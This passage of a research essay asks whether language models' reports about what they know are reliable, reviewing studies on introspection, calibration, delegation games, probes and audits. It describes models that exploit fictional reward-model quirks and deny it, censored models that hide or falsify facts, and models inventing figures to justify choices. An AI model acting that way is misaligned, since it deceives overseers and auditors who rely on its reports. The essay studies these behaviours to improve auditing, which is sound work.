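| Behavioural test specificity | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

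All four accuracy figures are now too high. An auditor who relied on them would think that claims to know an obscure composer's birth year were right 57 percent of the time, when the true figure is 43 percent.

She could not detect the problem from her results, because with six frequencies and six unknowns, the wrong estimates fit the data perfectly. A third set of questions might not help either. Suppose the model knows half of the years in that set, and the errors coincide at the same rates as before. Both tests will then give a yes for 42.1 percent of the questions, as the wrong estimates also predict. Adding sets can show that a test's accuracy varies, but it cannot reveal shared errors that occur at the same rates in every set.

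The extreme case is a second test that only repeats the first. If the auditor asks "Do you know his birth year?" twice about each composer and gets the same reply both times, both tests give a yes for 78 percent of the well-known composers and 42 percent of the obscure ones. The formulas then give both tests a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 1, even though the model's reports, as in the self-marked quiz, have been checked only against themselves.

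The modest auditor therefore has to assume that at least one of her tests beats chance, that each test is about equally accurate in both sets, and that the tests share few errors. It is easier to establish that the base rates differ, because if accuracy is constant, a clear difference in the share of yes results shows that they do. She can find evidence for the first two assumptions by checking a few answers and adding more sets. She has to justify the third largely from what she knows about how the tests work.

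Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests on the arm, which are much more alike. A model's self-report and its answers to reworded questions are also alike, since both come from the same parameters and training text. To justify assuming independence, the auditor needs a second test that can be right when the model has learned something false, and that won't fail just because the self-report does.

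## The sceptical position: reports may not draw on self-knowledge at all

A sceptic would say the auditor has been calibrating her tests too soon, because she has not yet established that the self-reports reflect anything specific to the model that gives them. Reports can be stable, fluent and often right even if they are based only on general beliefs about language models.

Suppose again that a model knows the birth years of 80 percent of well-known composers and 20 percent of obscure ones. It says "I know" about every well-known composer and "I don't know" about every obscure one. If the auditor asks about equal numbers of each, 80 percent of these reports will be right, and the reports will stay the same however she words the question. But the model has only applied the rule that models tend to retain what people have often written about, and someone who had never used this model could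 have given the same reports by applying that rule.

### Asking a stranger

Psychologists have found this problem in people too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when someone asked whether the position could have mattered, they denied it.

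Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows where wrong explanations like these come from. Participants memorised pairs of words, some of which made particular answers to later questions more likely. People who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson asked participants which words had influenced them, and asked outsiders to guess which words would influence people. The outsiders' guesses were unrelated to the words' real effects, but closely matched what the participants said had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theories about what influences people.

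Accuracy alone cannot show how someone arrived at a report, so the decisive control is an outsider with the same public information. If the outsider does equally well, we need not suppose that the speaker has looked inward. If the speaker does better, she has an advantage that philosophers call privileged access.

The meaning of a tie depends on how well both groups did. Both of Nisbett and Wilson's groups did badly, so their tie showed that the participants did not know what had influenced them. When both groups do well, a tie gives no evidence for self-knowledge but does not rule it out, because the speaker may have looked inward while the stranger worked the answer out.

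### Models that predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with language models in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model to predict a property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be odd or even. They asked for a property because a model asked for the response itself could simply have answered the prompt. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the real prompt in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was correct.

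At first the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of questions not used in training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

To create an outsider, they trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. GPT-4o was generally more capable, but Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. In a further experiment, they changed a model's behaviour without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behaviour, and its predictions shifted to match.

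Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict properties of its own responses by self-simulation, in which it computes the response internally and then reads off the property. A model could use a similar process to report on its knowledge, by starting to retrieve a composer's birth year and registering whether anything came up. The experiments do not show that models do this in ordinary use, because these models needed special training first. Even after training, they could not predict properties of long responses such as stories, and they did no better on related tests of self-awareness.

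### Comparing a model with its near twins

GPT-4o may also have been too different from Llama to be a fair outsider. It learned from different data, so it might have been bad at predicting Llama for reasons that had nothing to do with introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore used outsiders as similar as possible to the model in question. It tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

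They measured in two ways how strongly each model preferred one sentence to another that differed from it in a single grammatical feature. The direct measure uses the probability *P* that the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it anything:

- Direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, using eight wordings. They compared the probabilities of its two answers and averaged over both orders of the options. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. If models had privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than its similarity to the other models would predict.

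The analysis excluded sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, leaving 294. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of nearly identical models about as well as they matched its own. The correlation was significantly lower only for entirely unrelated models, by 0.03. After Song and colleagues adjusted for similarity between models, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two continuations of a text, also found no self-advantage. It used four sets of 1,000 items, ranging from Wikipedia sentences to random strings of words.

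The models usually identified the grammatical sentence correctly, so they had not misunderstood the questions. However, the questions were about good English, so a model that answered from rules in grammar books would be doing what the researchers asked, even if it assigned a higher probability to the other sentence. This criticism applies less to the second experiment, where the question was closer to what the direct method measured. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that a model's answers about language reveal its own habits, but weaker evidence about whether a model can tell that it knows a particular fact.

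### What counts as privileged access

Some researchers think that a model can introspect without knowing its own states better than an outsider could. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models? (2025)*, by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition, on which a model introspects if it describes an internal state correctly and that state helped to cause the description. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. A model wrote a sentence about elephants, considered how adventurous it was, and correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low.

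*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a man's temperature while he is asleep. When the man wakes, he reads the thermometer and correctly reports that he has a fever. The lightweight definition counts his report as introspection because his body temperature caused it, although anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Under the paper's stricter definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could using the same amount of computation or less.

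The introspection need not be perfectly reliable. It can still count as privileged access if an outsider could learn the same thing through a laborious study of the model's activations, because asking the model would save that work. For the report "I know when he was born", easier methods include looking at how famous the composer is and asking the model for the year. The report shows privileged access only if it predicts the model's success better than easy methods like these.

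To test the temperature example, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, crazy or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. The researchers then showed all four models sentences written at clearly high or clearly low temperatures. A model judging its own temperature was no more accurate than a model judging another's, and neither did better than chance.

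As in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, insiders and outsiders did equally badly. The failure is unsurprising because software applies the temperature setting after the model has computed its scores for the next word. The setting can affect the model only through the words already chosen, which an outsider can also read. A fact stored in a model's parameters, by contrast, can influence the model's processing before any word appears. The experiment therefore supports the stricter definition more than it supports a general conclusion about what models can know about themselves.

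### Stable answers about models in general

*Strangers to Themselves* applies the outsider test more broadly, to twelve models and nine evaluations of behaviour. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Others covered behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking policies while acting as an agent. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated how well these predictions correlated with its measured behaviour. They then compared the predictions with others that did not depend on the model's view of itself.

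| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its statement about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction from those same results | 0.28 |
| Its prediction about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
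| The average of what other models predicted about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models. After allowing for the average behaviour of other models, predictions based on the exact questions still had a small correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, though this could reflect careful reading of the questions as well as self-knowledge.

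The self-reports were highly consistent but predicted behaviour poorly. Random variation in a report limits how well it can predict behaviour. In test theory, the highest possible correlation with a perfectly measured behaviour is the square root of the report's reliability, so a reliability of 0.8 would still allow a correlation of about 0.89. The observed correlations were far lower, so unstable answers cannot explain the poor predictions.

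Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example. It made the same prediction for every subject, that it would give in to a user's objection 0 percent of the time, but its measured rates varied by subject. The average behaviour of other models predicted that variation with a correlation of 0.37, while Llama's constant answer could not predict it.

*Strangers to Themselves* suggests that models learn a common picture of AI assistants from their training text, which would explain why the answers are stable and why different models agree. Asking about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did make the answers more flattering. Models told only about the situation estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour as 0.15 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate for AI agents in general.

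The sample included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

These results do not directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues. Whether one answer will be odd or even depends on a computation that the model can carry out when asked. But as *Strangers to Themselves* points out, no single computation contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. The paper also reports that training four models on records of their own behaviour taught them some narrow self-predictions, but changed the behaviour they were predicting. Knowing one composer's birth year is more like the odd-or-even question, so the poor results for broad tendencies may not carry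 over to it. The sceptic's case is strong for statements about broad tendencies, such as "I rarely make things up".

### Choices instead of reports

If models' statements about themselves mostly repeat general beliefs, an auditor could ignore the statements and watch what the models do. Researchers have long studied animals this way. An animal that declines a difficult trial but accepts an easy one may be responding to its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapts this approach in what he calls the delegate game.

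1. The model first answers several hundred difficult questions. Ackerman records which answers are right and, where the developer makes them available, the probabilities that the model assigned to each option.
2. The model then sees 50 other questions with its own answers, unmarked, and learns whether an imaginary teammate got each question right, without seeing the teammate's answers. It can work out from this how good the teammate is.
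3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible.
4. Ackerman checks whether the model delegates the questions that it got wrong in step 1, or about which its probabilities showed more uncertainty.
5. He removes the part of this relationship that visible signs of difficulty can explain. These include the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, an estimate by the model itself of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

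Step 5 stands in for an outsider who sees the question but not the model. If the model simply delegated every question that looked hard, no relationship should remain.

Many of the 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, did show a weak remaining relationship. The partial correlation between delegating and earlier mistakes was at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. For uncertainty, a more sensitive measure, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

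The models also made poor use of whatever signal they had. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than others, although they were better than average at those questions. Some, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to an excellent teammate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above the better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

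Ackerman compared these choices with ordinary statements of confidence. In most cases, the statements were more closely related to visible signs of difficulty, and less closely related to the model's uncertainty, than the choices were. An auditor who can set up such a game may therefore learn more from it than from asking the model how sure it is.

The reasons models gave for their choices were much less useful. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes volunteered an explanation that cited its score on the 50 earlier questions, though nobody had told it the score. It claimed 11 correct answers in one explanation and 32 in others. It sometimes seemed to adjust the figure to suit its decision, much as the shoppers said they had chosen among identical stockings for their quality.

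### Playing the game without self-monitoring

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, published in May 2026, argues that models can solve tasks of this kind without monitoring themselves. It re-examines an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that resembles biofeedback, in which people learn to control their heart rate or brain activity by watching live readings of it. The researchers measured one aspect of a model's activations as it read many sentences, and labelled each sentence by whether the value was high or low. They then showed the model some of the labelled sentences and had it label new ones. It succeeded, and they concluded that it could monitor its activations.

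The sentences described actions, some of which were wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. The measurement partly reflected whether the action was wrong, so a model could have found the right labels by judging the actions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* removed this connection by shuffling the moral labels before deriving the measurement from them. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the most common label. For measurements derived without moral labels, a simple classifier generally matched or beat the model, although it received only the representations of the words from before the model began processing them.

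The same problem appeared in another of the paper's experiments, which tested whether a model favours a fact it remembers (that Paris is the capital of France) over a false claim in the prompt (that it is Rome). The models had to predict which of three levels the strength of the remembered answer would fall into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 percent. Classifiers given only the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" scored 50 and 57 percent.

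The experiment with shuffled labels is less conclusive than it looks. A model that could monitor some of its states might still fail it, because an arbitrary pattern of activity may be harder to learn from examples than one connected with right and wrong answers. The classifier results are a stronger objection, since they show directly that the input was enough.

The paper did not test the delegate game, but the objection applies there too. Ackerman could remove only the signs of difficulty he had thought to measure, and he acknowledges that others may remain. Some models may also have learned in training which types of question they tend to get wrong. A stricter test would compare a model's choices with a classifier trained on the full text of the questions to predict which ones that model would miss. If the model's choices still predicted its mistakes better than the classifier did, cues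 in the questions would be a much less likely explanation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model that labels a film review as positive also uses its internal states, yet nobody says it is introspecting on its feelings about the film. Introspection in the paper's strong sense requires a process that represents another process and can fail separately from it. Behaviour alone cannot establish that such a process exists, so researchers would have to look inside the model, as those who traced the responses to concept injection began to do.

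### Reports as measurements

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine doubts that even people's introspective reports can justify much in the science of consciousness. She treats a report as a measurement and argues that it must meet at least a minimal standard for measurements before anyone can use it as evidence. She thinks introspective reports do not meet this standard, a position she calls dark pessimism.

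Her argument is about people, but models' reports give some reason for similar pessimism. An auditor can correct these reports only by knowing how they err. Models make themselves look better when a question mentions "you", and *Strangers to Themselves* found in one experiment that the relationship between self-assessment and behaviour was opposite in different models. A correction that worked for one model could therefore make another's reports less accurate, so an auditor would have to calibrate each model separately, and perhaps again after each round of training.

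Still, Irvine's pessimism is more persuasive about a model's reports of its feelings than about its reports of what it knows, because an auditor can check reports of knowledge against the model's answers.

### When inference is good enough

A defender of self-reports can reply that an auditor only needs them to be accurate. If "I don't know" reliably marks questions that the model will get wrong, it hardly matters whether the model introspected or inferred its ignorance from the obscurity of the topic. People often make the same kind of inference about themselves. A man asked for a telephone number from 1995 may say, without trying to recall it, that he won't remember it, and he is probably right.

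This is a good reply, and the evidence supports it for broad areas of knowledge. In the capability evaluation in *Strangers to Themselves*, the models tended to do badly on the same subjects. The average performance of the other models correlated at 0.83 with a model's own. A model that reasoned well about models in general could therefore report quite accurately which subjects it was good at.

However, an auditor who can make the same inference learns nothing from such reports. The table compares two models that both know the birth years of 80 percent of well-known composers and 20 percent of obscure ones. One model follows the rule about fame, while the other's reports depend on whether it knows the year, with the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 used earlier.

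| | Reports follow the rule about fame | Reports depend on whether the model has the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are right, with equal numbers of each kind of composer | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that it knows a well-known composer's year after "I know" | 80% | 92% |
| The same after "I don't know" | Never says this | 36% |
| Chance that it knows an obscure composer's year after "I know" | Never says this | 43% |
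| The same after "I don't know" | 20% | 3% |

Both models are right equally often. The auditor learns from the rule only what she could have inferred from the composer's fame, while the other model's reports help her decide which individual answers to check. Comparing the reports with an outsider's guesses would show this difference, which an overall accuracy score would hide.

### Facts that belong to one model

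Inference from what is true of models in general cannot reveal a fact peculiar to one model. Suppose researchers train a secret into one of 100 otherwise identical models, and an auditor asks each model whether it is withholding anything. Each answers no because it infers that models usually have no secrets. These answers are right 99 percent of the time, but they don't help the auditor find the model with the secret. If the researchers had planted secrets in half the models, the same answers would have been right only half the time.

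*Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of a model's behaviour is peculiar to it in this way. If *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that errors of measurement would allow, then:

- Share peculiar to the model = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

The share was about 0.04 for capability but about 0.97 for policy violations by models acting as agents. In one evaluation of such violations, the average behaviour of other models had no predictive value (correlation −0.09). Self-knowledge would have been most valuable here, but the models' predictions about themselves reached a correlation of only 0.11, even after they had seen the start of each task. This may be partly because a long task is hard to predict from its beginning.

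A planted secret can also make self-knowledge much easier to test. If researchers choose one of 50 words at random and train it into a model as a secret, an outsider who knows everything about models in general still has only a 1 in 50 chance of guessing it. A model that names the word far more often than that must be drawing on something that its own training put there. The same reasoning applies to the random preferences about washing machines that researchers trained into a model without describing them to it. If a model denies having a secret, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also have learned to keep the secret.

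## What can serve as the answer key for a model's knowledge

A planted secret is easy to check because researchers know what they trained into the model. For anything else a model might know, an auditor needs an answer key, a set of independent checks that she treats as settling what the model knows. The ambitious and modest positions differ on whether a doubter must also accept this key, but both first require agreement on what counts as a model knowing something.

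### What it means for a model to know something

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a belief dispositional because it is inactive but can become active, while an occurrent belief is active at the moment. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights (the parameters learned in training) would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations occurrent ones. On this account, a model's knowledge of a composer's birth year is dispositional. An auditor usually has to activate it by asking, and one failed attempt may mean only that her question didn't activate the knowledge.

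Some philosophers deny that models believe anything, since belief seems to require a mind. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. An auditor can use "know" in a similarly broad sense, because she mainly wants to predict whether the model can supply the year.

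Models also answer inconsistently. Chalmers takes a stable correct answer as a sign of a true belief and a stable wrong answer as a sign of a false one. If the answer changes with the wording, the model may have no definite belief, which he compares to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. He also describes a model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower but did not name the tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", so it is hard to say whether the model believed the tower was in Rome.

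*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures knowledge by degree. The researchers ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and calculate the share of correct answers. A model that gives the right birth year in seven of ten tries knows it to degree 0.7. This is a good working definition, though it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and withheld answers as ignorance.

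### Looking up the answers

The simplest key is a reference book. The auditor asks questions with public answers and marks the replies. If the model also states how confident it is, she can compare its confidence with its results using the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

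- Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A model that says 70 percent scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Suppose the real chance of a correct answer is *q*. The expected score is then:

- *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the real chance. The second term does not depend on the chance the model states and is largest when the real chance of success is one half, so the auditor should not compare scores from different sets of questions.

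AUROC is the usual measure of whether a model is more confident about the questions it gets right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence is unrelated to its correctness scores 0.5. Halving every stated confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but could greatly change the Brier score.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the models could partly tell which arithmetic and programming problems they could solve, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. The researchers worried that the models had only learned how hard questions are in general. When they compared two models trained on different text, each was somewhat better at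 predicting its own success than the other's.

Recent models' scores vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Lower scores are better, and a model that guessed at random and reported 25 percent confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing with 25 percent confidence, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

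Models can be much worse calibrated on harder questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving. The model gave its chance for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. Its estimates implied that it would resolve about 54 of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, but it resolved 9.

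The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have earned by giving every conjecture a 10 percent chance. Unlike a constant forecast, though, its estimates distinguished to some extent between the conjectures it would resolve and those it would not, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Its reported probabilities were therefore far too optimistic, but still useful for choosing which conjectures to try first.

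No answer key existed for these conjectures, so Khaitan and colleagues relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Readers still have to accept that the formal statements match the original conjectures, and a few of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain. The failures are less certain than the successes because the model might have resolved more conjectures with more time.

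### What a right or wrong answer shows

Most doubters will accept a good reference book as the answer key, but they may not accept that a right answer shows knowledge, since it may be a guess. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions whose answers the model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models generally reported 25 percent confidence, as they should when guessing, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were less plausible than the researchers intended.

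A wrong answer is even weaker evidence of ignorance. Another category in *ConfidenceBench* asks for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Some models refused, mostly on copyright grounds, and *ConfidenceBench* scored each refusal as a random guess with 25 percent confidence. That was reasonable for comparing models, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused most look better than they were. But it meant that a model that knew the word and refused to repeat it was treated the same as one that had never seen the book.

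An auditor can expose a false "I know" by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, but confirming an "I don't know" requires assuming that the model was trying to answer correctly.

### The probabilities of possible outputs

An auditor with access to a model's output probabilities can learn something about its confidence without asking. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

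- *P*(answer) = *P*(first token) × *P*(second token, given the first) × …

If a model gives "1843" a probability of 0.6 and "1834" a probability of 0.2, the auditor could treat 0.6 as the model's real confidence in "1843" and compare it with the confidence the model reports. Song and colleagues used such probabilities as the direct measure of a model's grammatical preferences.

The method dates back to at least 2020, when *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* used it on question-answering models and found that their probabilities were poorly calibrated. One difficulty is that a model can express the same answer in several ways, so "Washington" and "George Washington" each get only part of the probability for the first president. Kadavath and colleagues got much better results by labeling the options with letters and having the model choose a letter. The training that turns a model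 into an assistant distorted the probabilities, though a simple adjustment largely corrected this.

These probabilities can be more informative than the confidence that models state. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of a model's probability over possible outputs separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two signals on hard questions with ten options, which the main models answered correctly 16 to 29 percent of the time. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their output probabilities. The probabilities were closer to the models' accuracy, but generally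 still too high.

When a model's stated confidence disagrees with its probabilities, the probabilities may be wrong. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then choose a confidence category. Its stated confidence was reasonably informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. They then took activations from the line break just after an answer and swapped them between trials. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the model's stated confidence in a high-confidence one, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence did not have these effects.

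Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms its confidence while answering and retrieves it later. The activations at the line break also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the output probabilities left unexplained. A report can therefore draw on information that is missing from the probabilities. That information may not help predict whether the answer is right, so an auditor has to test both the stated confidence and the probabilities on questions with known answers before using one to correct the other.

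Using a model's probabilities as the answer key assumes that they show what the model knows as well as what it is likely to write. This assumption fails when a model has been trained to withhold an answer it knows, because that training also lowers the answer's probability.

### Planted knowledge

Planting knowledge also gives researchers a control, since they can test an otherwise similar model without it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a model that other researchers had built for practising audits. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to believe that the program that scored its responses during training had various odd preferences, such as favouring responses that mentioned countries' populations in parentheses. The preferences were fictional, but the model learned to exploit them and to deny doing so.

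Dietz and colleagues wanted the model to admit this. They trained a small set of extra parameters, which they call an honest persona, and left it off while the model wrote its response. They then switched it on and asked the model to review the response. The training examples covered other kinds of misbehaviour but none of the fictional preferences.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses correctly flagged | Clean responses correctly passed |
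|---|---|---|
| The audit model without the honest persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The audit model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

An auditor who took the denials in the top row at face value could be badly wrong. The model denied every exploit, although it had information that let it identify nearly all of them after further training. The reviews often described the fictional preferences in detail, which an outsider could not have done from the responses alone.

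The ordinary Llama serves as the outsider, but unlike the audit model, it was not trained as an honest reviewer, and that training could explain some of the gap. The audit model might also recognise an exploit by reading the response, as any informed reader could, without having access to its reasons for writing it. This second possibility matters little when testing whether the model knows about the preferences, but a great deal when testing whether it can report its own reasons.

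In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, Dietz and colleagues estimated how much the reviews depended on surface cues. They swapped the instructions attached to responses, so that a response written under a biased instruction appeared with a neutral one, and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma reviewed its own responses. When they trained and tested Gemma on responses written by a Qwen model, which Gemma could not have remembered writing, accuracy fell by 4.5 points after the swap. They attribute those 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate, and it depends on the cues being equally useful in both models' responses.

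The honest persona was also very poor at detecting invented statistics, a task close to reporting knowledge, unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. A model that can report a planted habit may therefore still be unable to distinguish a date it recalled from one it made up.

Someone who doubts the model's reports can accept planted knowledge as an answer key if they trust the training records and see evidence that the training worked. They can still dispute whether the result applies to facts the model learned through ordinary training, because a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find.

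### Models trained to censor

To avoid that problem, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses models that already conceal information. Qwen3 models from China often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts but have learned to suppress them.

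The researchers made the key in several steps.

1. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test.
2. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, each question 20 times and extracted individual facts from its responses.
3. They kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times and a different model confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts.
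4. They asked the censored models each question ten times and had another model judge which facts they mentioned or contradicted.

They then tried to get the censored models to reveal more. Some methods changed only the prompt, for example by putting 16 unrelated questions and truthful answers before the real question. Another trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. This training raised the share of facts that one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, supplied over ten responses from 26 percent to 73 percent.

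The training examples did not contain the censored facts, so the model must have known most of them already. An auditor who treated every fact missing from the first ten responses as unknown to the model would have been wrong about nearly two thirds of those facts. The model may not have concealed all of them, since a short answer leaves out things it would tell anyone who asked. Some of the facts that appeared later may have been good guesses. Even so, neither leaving out a fact nor giving a false answer was a reliable sign of ignorance.

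Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own responses. When they presented a response as another model's work, the censored model recognised false responses almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking the model directly whether its last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements worked less well. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported such statements more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

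Skeptics who accept this answer key have to trust two other language models about the facts, though they could check the facts themselves. They also have to accept that the methods drew out facts the model already knew rather than helping it guess. For the 27 percent of facts that never appeared, the experiment cannot show whether the model did not know them or was still hiding them.

### Probes of internal activations

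A probe might detect knowledge that never reaches the output. To build one, researchers record a model's activations on sentences that they know to be true or false, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest probes learn a direction *v* and score any new activations *h* by how far they point that way:

- Probe score = *h* · *v*

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to check models' numeric self-reports about wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, rather than knowledge. They made the wellbeing probe, for example, by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be happy with those when it was instructed to be sad. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and read the probe before and after the question.

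The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier reading. Only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state showed a significant positive relationship, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings. For the reading after the question, 19 combinations showed such a relationship, and in those the probe explained an average of 13.6 percent. The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after an ordinary user message, and a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. The ratings were also not very specific, since a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

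Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings do depend on something inside the models. But a rating that mainly follows the model's state after the question is a poor measure of its state before the question. Martorell and Bianchi also admit that their probes may measure something closer to the emotion a model expresses than to an independent inner state. After the question, the probe may even pick up the number that the model is about to give, in which case the stronger relationship would partly be a comparison of the rating with itself.

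Asking a model about a birth year does not change what is stored in its weights, so the problem that asking can change the thing being measured should be less serious for reports of knowledge. Asking may disturb a model's confidence more easily. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest reading confidence just after the model answers, before it has to give a number for how confident it is.

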